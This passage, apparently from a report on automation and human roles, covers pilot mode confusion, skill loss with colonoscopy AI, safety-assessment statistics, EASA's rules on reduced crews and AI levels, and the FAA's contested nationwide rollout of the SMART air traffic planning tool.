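Pilots can also misunderstand the automation even when they keep all their old skills. An airliner's autopilot and automatic throttle have several modes, and the same control can have different effects in each. Mode confusion happens when the pilot is wrong about which mode the system is in. In 1994, Sarter and Woods tested airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator and found that most of their difficulties with the flight computer came from losing track of its mode or not fully understanding how it worked. The pilots coped well in ordinary situations, which could hide these gaps for years.

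As Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco in 2013, the pilot's actions put the Boeing 777's automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer maintained speed. The pilots were ready to take over, but they believed the throttle was still maintaining speed and did not notice how slow the aircraft had become until too late. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

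More practice at flying by hand would not necessarily prevent this, because the mistake was about what the automation was doing. Auto-GCAS largely avoids the problem because it does only one thing and then stops. For a system with many modes, designers can remove some or make mode changes easier to notice, and instructors can train pilots on unusual combinations of modes.

### Whether scheduled practice preserves skill

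Regular manual work is the obvious remedy for fading skills, and operators often ask for it. The best support for it comes from Haslbeck and Hoermann, who found that recent flying practice predicted pilots' precision better than total experience or time since flight school did. If recent practice causes the greater precision, even very experienced pilots need to practice regularly, but a modest amount might restore their skill.

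The airlines had not assigned pilots to long-haul or short-haul flying at random, and the two groups also differ in the aircraft they fly, their age and how tired they are. An airline could test the remedy by giving a randomly chosen half of its long-haul pilots an extra manual approach in the simulator each month and comparing the two halves after a year. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) proposes a method for maintaining skills, but the proposal alone does not show that the method works.

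Pilots who steer by hand while following the map display and flight computer mainly practise the skill that Casner found most durable. To practise the other skills, they would have to work out their position and next step themselves, at least in a simulator, where a mistake is harmless.

Studies of colonoscopy give mixed evidence on whether regular practice without AI prevents deskilling. In the later period, the Polish doctors performed nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more unaided work than any airline would schedule, yet their unaided detection rate fell. Doctors in Japan had a similar mix of examinations with and without AI and showed no decline. If the Polish fall was real deskilling, frequent practice did not prevent it, perhaps because the doctors no longer searched as carefully when they worked without AI. Practice may need feedback, such as reviewing recordings to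 show doctors which growths they missed. Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

### Before-and-after comparisons and lasting use

A before-and-after comparison needs a group without the system to show what would have happened anyway. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI with 97 that did not have it yet. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others. The gain relative to the control facilities was 4.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.2 that a before-and-after comparison alone would give.

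That study is also rare evidence that operators' opinions can influence adoption. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 124 of the doctors answered a survey. Nearly 78 per cent liked the technology, and about three quarters said they used it in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance examinations. Half thought it gave too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The organisation used the survey and the detection rates in deciding to buy the devices for all its facilities. The doctors who answered may have been keener on the technology than those who didn't, and the researchers had no records of which examinations used the AI.

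The organisation made that decision before anyone knew whether the devices prevent cancer or erode skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a large US analysis in which patients examined with AI had interval cancers at nearly half the rate of earlier patients. That is a major benefit if AI caused it, but equipment and patients may also have changed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that a US guideline made no recommendation on the technology because its long-term benefit is uncertain.

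Years of continued use would not settle the question. Doctors don't see the growths they miss, so they can be satisfied with a tool that has made them less careful. Hospitals also tend to keep equipment they have paid for and trained people to use. And if a tool weakens unaided skill, working without it gets harder, which makes the tool seem more valuable. In early 2022, a manager at the Polish centres who compared days with and without AI would have seen that doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 examinations on the AI days, which would have been a good reason to keep the system. But even on those days, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 than they had the previous autumn, before the AI arrived.

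## Safety assessment and the pace of automation

The US Veterans Health Administration bought colonoscopy AI for all its facilities before anyone knew whether it would erode doctors' skill. Wiener and Curry (1980) described the same problem in airliner cockpits in *Flight-Deck Automation*, published by NASA. They wrote that the pace of automation was "outstripping one's ability to comprehend all the implications for crew performance", and suspected that cockpits might already have too much automation.

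They considered it unrealistic to halt cockpit automation until people fully understood its effects. Instead, they asked designers and airlines to proceed carefully, use whatever guidelines existed, and watch for signs of trouble in training and in service.

The paper also explains why a halt was unlikely. Cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate most cockpit tasks, and investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error. Fuel prices were also rising fast, and an analysis of one large US airline found that using 3 per cent less fuel could increase its profits by 23 per cent.

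### The evidence from 1980

Wiener and Curry based their argument on accidents, incident reports and interviews with crews and airline managers. Four of the accidents show different ways automation and crews can fail together.

| Flight | What the automation did | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern L-1011, Miami, 1972 | The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descent | Worked on a faulty landing gear light and missed an altitude alert | Flew into the ground |
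| Texas International DC-9, Denver, 1976 | Gave a false stall warning during take-off | Abandoned the take-off at about 150 knots | Ran off the runway, with some injuries |
| Allegheny BAC 1-11, Rochester, 1978 | Correctly warned three times about the approach | Landed anyway, 61 knots too fast | Ran off the runway, with one serious injury |
| Swift Aire Nord 262, Los Angeles, 1979 | Feathered the propeller of a working engine | Shut down the other engine | Fatal crash into the sea |

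Feathering turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air, so that a dead engine causes less drag. The Nord 262 had a device that did this automatically, to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine after a power failure. In this case, a broken hose triggered the device, and the crew then shut down the wrong engine.

The evidence on skill loss was less direct. One training manager reported that good co-pilots became passive after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these co-pilots moved to the older Boeing 707 to become captains, the airline had to double their en-route training time. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill, and many crew members already switched off the autopilot now and then to stay in practice.

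These cases were chosen to illustrate types of problem, so they can't show how common the problems were or whether automation did more harm than good overall. Airliner accident rates have fallen a great deal since 1980, while cockpits have become far more automated. That fall is evidence against the suspicion that automation had already gone too far, though better engines, training and navigation also contributed to it. The lower rates don't show that anyone understood how automation affected crews.

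Wiener and Curry listed questions that nobody could yet answer, including how quickly manual skills fade and how often pilots must practise to keep them. Gillen's test of airline pilots' basic flying was published 30 years later, and researchers still can't say how much practice is enough.

### Automation of control and automation of monitoring

Wiener and Curry pointed out that warning systems are automation too, since they do monitoring that a person would otherwise do. They therefore described cockpits along two separate dimensions, who controls the aircraft and who does the monitoring.

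| | A person monitors | A computer monitors |
|---|---|---|
| **A person controls** | The pilot flies by hand and watches the instruments | The pilot flies by hand and an alarm warns of high ground |
| **A computer controls** | The autopilot lands the aircraft and the pilots watch it | The autopilot flies and an alarm warns of high ground |

Doing everything by hand brings a high workload and fatigue, while heavy automation brings boredom, complacency and loss of competence. An airline can automate monitoring without automating control, or control without monitoring. An alarm leaves the pilot flying, whereas an autopilot turns the pilot into a monitor, the role that Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

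The pace argument is therefore stronger for automated control, which changes more of the operator's job than automated monitoring does. But automated monitoring can also change behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. Wiener and Curry asked when crews start to treat an alarm as their main source of information instead of a backup. They also worried about the number of alarms, which rose from 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747. A single fault could set off many alarms, some misleading.

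A moderately reliable machine may be more dangerous than a very unreliable or nearly perfect one, because it seems reliable but still fails often enough to matter. Operators of a very unreliable machine are used to dealing with failures, and operators of a nearly perfect one seldom have to. If so, a safety assessment can go out of date when the machine improves, since operators who caught the old version's frequent errors may miss the new version's rare ones.

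### Ground proximity warnings and the cost of delay

Wiener and Curry's best example of successful automation was the ground proximity warning system, which alerts the crew when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or approaching it too fast. Congress mandated it in 1974, and crashes into terrain then fell sharply in the United States and worldwide. Pilots often complained about its false alarms. Wiener and Curry considered these alarms annoying and potentially dangerous, but still judged the system very favourably overall.

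This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have caused part of the fall. But if the device caused even a modest share of it, waiting until engineers had fixed the false alarms would have led to more deaths.

An invented example shows when it is better to wait for a safety study. Suppose experts think a new alarm has an 80 per cent chance of preventing three crashes a year and a 20 per cent chance of causing three a year by distracting crews. A two-year study would settle which is true. If the alarm is good, waiting for the study allows six crashes that it would have prevented, or 4.8 on average given the 80 per cent chance that it is good. Installing the alarm now causes an average of 0.6 crashes for every year that a bad one would stay in service. Waiting therefore reduces crashes only if a bad alarm would stay in service for more than eight years. If the experts thought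 the two possibilities equally likely, the threshold would be two years.

The case for waiting depends heavily on how quickly people would notice a harmful system and remove it. Crews easily notice a false alarm, but a gradual loss of skill or care could go unnoticed for years.

### Waiting, deploying in stages, or deploying and correcting

The most cautious policy is to deploy a system only once its effects on operators are known. This suits systems whose harm would be severe, hidden or hard to reverse, and whose benefits are small. Taken literally, though, it would rule out nearly every system, because some effects appear only after years of use.

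Another policy is to deploy in stages, with rules set in advance for when to expand and when to stop. This limits the number of people exposed to a bad system and leaves a group without it for comparison. It also takes longer, so if the system is good, some people must wait longer to benefit from it.

The fastest policy is to deploy widely and correct problems as they appear. It works when problems are visible and easy to fix. For example, Wiener and Curry reported that many airline pilots avoided one autopilot function because it rocked the wings and made passengers uncomfortable. Designers learned what to fix from the pilots' refusal to use it, without needing a crash to reveal the problem.

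Wiener and Curry's advice is closest to deploying and correcting, since they asked for watchfulness but did not say what should make an airline stop. Two of the accidents they describe suggest watchfulness is not enough. Unwanted feathering was not unusual on the Nord 262, and both of the Denver pilots had experienced false stall warnings on earlier take-offs. A rule that took a device out of service after a set number of false activations might have prevented either accident, but it would also have removed the device's protection.

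Choosing the stopping rule involves the same trade-off. Suppose that two aircraft get too close about once in every 1,000 hours of work at an air traffic control centre, and the centre tries out a new tool for 2,000 hours. It would expect two events even if the tool had no effect. If it stops the trial at the fifth event, it will wrongly stop a harmless tool about one time in 20. If the tool triples the rate, the centre will catch it about seven times in ten. Setting the rule in advance matters because managers who have already paid for the tool will find it easy to explain away the fifth event.

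### How long assessment takes

The time needed depends on how common the outcome is. For a fairly common one, such as finding an adenoma during a colonoscopy, a standard formula gives the number of procedures needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 28 per cent to 22 per cent, similar to the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, takes roughly 820 procedures per group. The four Polish centres did nearly that many in three months.

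A smaller effect takes much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 28 per cent to 25 per cent would take about 3,400 procedures per group, or more than a year of the Polish centres' work for each group. These figures assume that procedures are independent, but some doctors find more than others, so a study that compares different doctors would need more procedures. Adding patients also can't shorten a study of skill loss if the loss takes five years to develop.

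Accidents are much harder to study. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of seeing no accidents in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the rate of about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To exclude a rate above 1 in 100,000, an organisation would need about 300,000 operations without an accident, which takes more than eight years at 100 operations a day. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 474,000 operations, even if the accident was bad luck.

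This undermines a strict policy of waiting, because only wide use could supply that many operations. Beforehand, an organisation can learn how people respond to failures by inserting failures in a simulator or a joint evaluation. Once the system is in use, the organisation can count events that are more common than accidents, such as aircraft coming too close to each other. These counts help only if the events lead to accidents often enough to be a useful warning.

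### One pilot at the controls in cruise

European regulators have recently had to apply this reasoning to a proposed change in pilots' roles. In 1980, airlines and crews were arguing over whether airliners needed three people in the cockpit or two. Aircraft manufacturers now propose letting one of the two pilots sleep during cruise on long flights while the other flies alone, so that these flights need fewer pilots. EASA explains that current rules require two pilots on duty at the controls of every jet airliner.

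EASA said it would allow the change only if it was at least as safe as flying with two pilots, and commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The study, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two simulator experiments. The researchers went through what could happen during a flight, from a fuel leak to a bomb threat, and asked what would change if one pilot was asleep. They concluded that nobody could currently show the change would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

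One problem is noticing that the pilot is ill. In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to detect that their fellow pilot was incapacitated. A fellow pilot notices illogical actions, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask questions. Rutten and colleagues found that cameras, heart monitors and other sensors are not yet as accurate as a fellow pilot, especially when the incapacitation is only partial. They also doubted that pilots would accept such close monitoring.

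Waking the other pilot takes time, and grogginess after sleep can then impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. People are also poor judges of their own recovery. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness. In one experiment, the woken pilot had to wait 15 minutes before making decisions, but most participants found this rule hard to follow when something had gone wrong, and some thought it unrealistic if the sleeping pilot was the captain.

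A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. Toilet breaks were another difficulty, because the experiments left one pilot alone for periods of 150 minutes and healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

Some results were favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a rest period had just been cut short, though the woken pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but few pilots took part. Current rules also already let one pilot fly alone while the other naps for up to 45 minutes.

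Rutten and colleagues concluded that the arrangement had not been shown to be safe, but they did not show that it is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the planned systems, so they could not estimate how well those systems would help. Being worse in some situations also doesn't establish that the arrangement is riskier overall. For example, pilots who slept in cruise might be more alert for landing, which could offset some of the danger, but the researchers could not tell whether pilots would be better rested.

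In this case, delay seems to do little harm. The researchers assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would not change, so they expected new costs for equipment and training but no savings. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, suspects that the real purpose is to relax those limits. It has an interest in keeping two pilots at work, but its suspicion could still be right. If the limits were relaxed, airlines could save money and would lose more by waiting. Even then, delaying a change that saves money would be easier to justify than delaying an alarm that prevents crashes.

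In January 2025, months before the final report, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. The agency did not tell manufacturers to stop work, however. It plans to concentrate on developing and introducing the new cockpit technology on two-pilot flights, and will consider other arrangements only if the technology proves its safety benefit there. EASA has thus separated adopting the technology from changing the human role. For example, a system that detects an unconscious pilot can go into service while a second pilot is still there to notice what it misses.

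### What regulators require

EASA also sorts AI by how much authority it has. The table matches the levels in EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning to the five versions of the tool for the two converging aircraft.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Closest version |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | (a) displays both aircraft, (b) warns of the conflict |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing an action | (c) proposes a turn |
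| 2A and 2B | The AI may decide and act, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time | (d) acts unless the controller objects |
| 3A | The AI, with a person monitoring remotely | (e) acts and reports afterwards, if the controller cannot readily override it |
| 3B | The AI, without human involvement | None |

The step from level 1 to level 2 roughly matches controllers' tipping point. In the experiments on manual takeover, the greatest harm came one step earlier, from 1A to 1B, where the machine starts to suggest actions. A regulator who relaxed the requirements for all of level 1 could overlook that harm. EASA holds the person accountable at level 2 even when the AI chooses and carries out the action, which creates the mismatch between responsibility and authority that Pritchett's group studied.

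The agency introduces AI in stages by limiting how critical its tasks can be. At first, it will allow systems trained on labelled examples in all but the most safety-critical functions, and systems that find patterns without labels in only the least critical ones. It will reconsider these limits once it has more experience, but the guidance doesn't specify how much is enough. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that explores level 3, in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether people could realistically perform their planned role when things go wrong.

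Nuclear regulators require a more explicit justification of roles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, asks an applicant to explain why it assigned each function to people, machines or both. The applicant must then test the finished design with operators in a simulator and keep monitoring their performance once the plant is running. The agency's draft rule for new reactors includes a similar duty. A regulator can therefore question the division of work before anyone builds the control room, though a well-written justification can still be wrong about what operators will do.

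In April 2025, the White House budget office set requirements for US government agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't meet the requirements. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Each agency therefore judges for itself whether its systems comply and whether a waiver is justified. The dispute over SMART, a US air traffic planning tool, also concerns how much testing is enough.

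The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness of the bias may not achieve much, because the nursing students at Ohio State could not tell which predictions were wrong, and a warning about automation bias would not have shown them which ones. A test of whether operators catch actual errors would be better evidence of effective oversight.

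These rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law postponing it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before that date.

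The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Wiener and Curry had worried that automation was outpacing research on crews, and here it also outpaced rule-making. Companies can keep introducing AI under existing law while the new rules are postponed.

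The Act applies to aviation through the EU's aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation.

### Failures that an assessment does not include

Requiring a safety assessment is easier than knowing how to do one. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues) describes this problem in electric aircraft that take off vertically, whose automation would give pilots unfamiliar roles. In a standard safety analysis, analysts work out what would happen if each part failed, including how the crew would respond. They can often rely on long experience with conventional aircraft, but they have little such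 experience with a new division of roles, and the industry has no agreed method for checking their assumptions.

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and the crews did not respond as the safety analysis had assumed. Aviation authorities then asked two industry committees, one on safety engineering and one on human factors, to improve how such analyses account for people. By 2025, a joint group had begun drafting reports.

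Some failures are missing from the analysis. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. A division of work that takes away people's ability to improvise could therefore pass an assessment that tests only known failures. This is a reason to keep monitoring after approval, however thorough the assessment was.

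### Whether assessment delays or enables adoption

Neogi and colleagues call certification a critical barrier to adopting these new aircraft. Certification takes time, but manufacturers would need some of that time anyway. A manufacturer that doesn't know how pilots will respond to a failure has an unsolved design problem, whether or not a regulator asks about it. Assessment itself delays a system only for the time it spends waiting after it is good enough to use. This delay is hard to measure because nobody knows before the assessment which systems are good enough.

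Assessment can also speed adoption by giving buyers and operators a reason to trust a system. Swedish regions began introducing AI in breast screening after the MASAI trial's early results, and training that let F-16 test pilots verify their system's reliability helped them trust it. Both systems also performed well, so these examples don't show that testing alone would have persuaded people to trust them.

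Clear rules can help developers choose a role for AI that regulators and operators are likely to accept. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, used EASA's levels to help define the limits of a digital assistant for controllers. In its strongest mode, the assistant can start a supporting task on its own, tell the controller and let them veto it, but keeping aircraft apart always remains the controller's job. The project consulted expert controllers about these limits while still designing the assistant. The drawback is that the assistant can't directly prevent the most serious errors, even if AI would be good at preventing them.

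EASA's assessment of proposals to fly with one pilot in cruise has delayed the change by at least three years, but it has also encouraged airlines to use the supporting technology with two pilots. Their experience could provide some of the missing evidence on whether a machine notices a pilot's incapacitation as fast as a colleague does, but not quickly. Rutten and colleagues put the probability that an older pilot becomes suddenly and completely incapacitated on the order of one in a million. If that were the rate per flight, airlines would need about 10 million flights to see ten cases, so most of the evidence will still have to come from simulators.

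## A case report on SMART, the US air traffic planning tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), an AI planning tool, from the Washington area to the whole country after 50 days, while Europe's aviation regulator postponed its decision on reduced crews to 2030. SMART predicts where too many flights will need the same airspace and recommends new routes or departure times. Controllers still separate aircraft themselves, which is the work they most want to keep. The president of their union described this division of work without objection in April 2026, but by September the union was complaining about how the FAA had built and introduced the tool.

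### The path of a recommendation

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers available. It updates its forecasts as conditions change during the day. The FAA says that SMART predicts "conflicts", by which the agency mostly means too many flights planning to use the same airspace or airport at once, not two aircraft about to collide.

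Suppose SMART predicts at noon that storms will push 22 aircraft into one sector, or block of airspace, at five o'clock, when its controllers can handle 18. It recommends sending five of them through a sector further west. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes the steps that follow:

1. FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
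2. The command centre passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
3. Managers at those facilities decide whether to act on it.

If the managers agree, the five flights go west, and the controllers there keep them apart from other traffic.

News reports differ on who can refuse SMART's recommendations. Pope and Ryan both report that local managers decide. Ortutay and Funk (2026) write in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that the command centre relays recommendations to controllers for consideration. If Pope and Ryan are right, a human makes the final decision, but it may not be the controller who handles the traffic. The controller in the western sector can turn or slow any of the five flights to keep them safely apart, but may have had no say in whether they entered the sector.

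This is a mild case of responsibility without authority. Traffic managers were rerouting flights long before SMART, so the problem isn't new, but SMART could add errors that are hard for controllers to see from their desks. For example, its staffing data might still include a controller who has gone home ill, so the western sector receives five aircraft it can't comfortably handle.

The three human reviews should catch some errors of this kind. If the specialists, the command centre and the local managers each independently caught half of the harmful recommendations, only one in eight would get through. But if the command centre and the managers assumed the specialists had already checked, half would get through. Adding reviewers helps only if each has the time and information to disagree.

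SMART probably changes the work of these reviewers more than that of controllers, who have been the main focus of the public debate. Someone who used to work out reroutes from weather maps and schedules may now mostly check routes that a machine proposes, the change Bainbridge warned about.

### From announcement to nationwide use

In April 2026, Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), said that SMART was "about preplanning, not about somehow separating airplanes", and that humans would separate the aircraft. Travel Tomorrow reported that Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, ruled out replacing controllers with AI that same month, and that a first version of SMART was expected in 2027.

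The FAA announced the contract on 22 June. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) names the winner as Air Space Intelligence, whose software airlines already used. The contract covers SMART and a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the core technical system of the national command centre. Ryan puts the contract's value at $875 million over 12 years, a figure that covers both systems.

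By June, the FAA planned to start using SMART in the autumn, earlier than the April report had suggested. FLYING Magazine reported that the FAA would begin in September with airspace at 24,000 feet and above. On 21 September, the FAA began limited use with flights at three Washington-area airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that the FAA then added the control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami before announcing the national extension.

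| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Limited use begins at three airports | 0 |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask for a pause | 18 |
| 13 October | House Democrats ask for an audit | 22 |
| 10 November | The FAA announces use in the airspace of all 22 en route centres | 50 |
| 20 December | A 90-day evaluation would end | 90 |

En route centres control aircraft between airports, so the November extension covered the airspace of the whole country.

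### The 90-day evaluation

The 90-day figure comes from a letter by the lawmakers who asked for a pause (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that they understood the Washington launch to be the first part of a phased rollout, with a 90-day evaluation before nationwide use. If they were right, the FAA expanded SMART nationwide 40 days before the evaluation was due to end. But the letter does not establish that the FAA had promised to wait, and the agency could also continue the evaluation while using SMART everywhere.

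In its statement of 10 November, the FAA called the first rollout successful, citing figures on time and fuel saved, and said it would now use SMART nationwide to reduce delays and fuel consumption. Ryan and Pope report that the FAA did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in the announcement. The agency's stated reason for going ahead was therefore that the tool had worked in Washington, which doesn't explain why 50 days were enough.

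The FAA could argue that waiting would have meant more delay and fuel use, though the estimated amounts are modest. The Washington rollout produced about 3.6 reroutes a day. If each of the 18 centres that did not yet have SMART had matched that rate, waiting another 40 days would have meant about 2,600 fewer reroutes. Based on the savings the agency reported, those reroutes would have saved roughly 430 hours of delay and 207,000 gallons of fuel, worth about $0.9 million at the fuel price BigGo Finance used.

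Waiting would also have kept a comparison group. While SMART ran in only a few centres, the FAA could compare them with the others on the same stormy days to see whether delays or controllers' workload changed more where staff had the tool. Once every centre has SMART, the agency has to compare each one with its own earlier results, unless it switches SMART off in randomly chosen centres on randomly chosen days.

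### What the FAA's results measure

The agency reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since 21 September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That adds up to 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons over 50 days.

The minutes saved are the difference between the actual flight and an estimate of the flight without SMART, so they depend on that estimate. Traffic managers would have rerouted some of these flights anyway. If they would have found half of the new routes themselves, SMART accounts for only half of the savings. The average also leaves out effects on other flights. If each reroute saved one flight 10 minutes but delayed another by 4 by crowding the next sector, the net gain would be 6 minutes.

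None of these figures measures the effect on operators. Shorter flights could still mean more work for controllers, because an efficient route for an airline may pass through a sector that is already busy. The FAA could measure workload by comparing the number of aircraft in each sector with SMART's forecast, and by asking controllers how hard the affected shifts were.

The count of 180 accepted reroutes also doesn't include the recommendations that specialists or managers rejected. If they had accepted 180 out of 200, SMART might match their judgement well, or they might have been approving almost everything without much checking. If they had accepted 180 out of 1,000, the tool would be adding a lot of reviewing for little benefit. Recording rejections and the reasons for them would be a simple way to measure reliance. Finding out whether people were right to accept the recommendations they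 did would take a joint evaluation.

The results are even weaker evidence about rare errors. If none of the 180 reroutes had caused a dangerous situation, the true rate could still be as high as one in 60 (at 95 per cent confidence). Completing the 90 days at the same pace would only have lowered that limit to about one in 108. An evaluation of that size could not have measured rare dangers well, so the early extension lost little evidence about them. The remaining 40 days would have been more useful for studying workload and rejected recommendations, because data on both accumulate every day.

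### The union's complaint

The day after the launch, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) quoted NATCA as saying that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. Major airlines had been involved and largely supported the system.

This complaint is consistent with what Daniels said in April, because he was describing what the tool would do and the union was now objecting to who had helped make it. A controller can be glad that the tool won't separate aircraft and still want to know how it determines which sectors get more traffic.

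Consulting airlines first is practical because SMART can only work if they accept changes to their routes and departure times. However, airlines that had been consulted still had doubts, including about testing. Daleo mentions industry concern about the system's maturity, and the lawmakers quote airline officials who doubted that it was "ready to immediately transform flight operations". BigGo Finance reports that airlines had warned that an abrupt change could cause unnecessary cancellations, although the chief executives of Delta and American backed the tool.

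NATCA's statements are limited evidence of what controllers think. The union has about 20,000 members, and its leaders' objections do not show how many of them agree. *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026) reported that in early September, before SMART was in use, more than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers criticised both the agency and the union. Relations were therefore already poor, and some controllers did not think the union spoke for them. The union also wants a larger share of modernisation money for its members. In *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (Hurt, 2026), Daniels pointed out that an earlier $30 billion request from Duffy included no extra funding for controllers.

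The complaint could still be true despite these interests. The FAA's fact sheet and contract announcement don't mention the union, but the announcement includes a statement from the airlines' trade association that its members were "coordinating closely" with the agency.

### What lawmakers asked

The letter of 9 October goes well beyond consultation. The lawmakers objected to testing AI in airspace where an airliner and a military helicopter had collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. They had heard from several sources that front-line staff learned of SMART a few days before the launch or not at all. They did not name the sources, so this is weaker evidence than the union's own statement. They asked Duffy and Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, to stop using SMART until they had answered questions on these subjects:

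- whether the FAA had completed its usual safety assessment and formally declared SMART ready for use, or had skipped any steps to meet the launch date
- how accurate the AI is, including in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage
- what training staff had received
- how much weight controllers and traffic management specialists should give its recommendations
- whether they could override one after local managers had accepted it, and how the FAA recorded overrides
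- what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation, and who would judge it

They also asked whether the FAA had classed SMART as high-impact AI under memorandum M-25-21, which would require testing and training before use.

The questions about training and overrides are the most relevant to role allocation, because a right to refuse is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. The letter also cites research on automation bias, noting that overworked people are especially prone to it.

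On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. Johnsson (2026) reports in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* that they wanted the office to review how the FAA had assessed the risks. According to Ortutay and Funk, the lawmakers wrote that front-line workers apparently had "little to no input" and had received limited training. They also worried that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Language models are known to invent facts, while a system that only forecasts traffic would be more likely to predict the wrong number of aircraft. The FAA mentions AI in its fact sheet but doesn't name the kind, so outsiders can't tell which of these faults to test for.

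### How the agency and the company replied

The FAA mostly answered by describing the division of roles. It states in its fact sheet that controllers are responsible for separation, and BigGo Finance quotes the agency as saying that SMART "cannot be used to replace the critical role air traffic controllers play". These assurances address the fear that a machine will take over, but not whether the specialists can spot a bad recommendation or whether anyone trained the staff who receive it.

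Bedford also spoke to some critics directly. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said a good conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2 October 2026). This suggests the agency had answers that could persuade a sceptic, but controllers and other lawmakers cannot check what was said in private.

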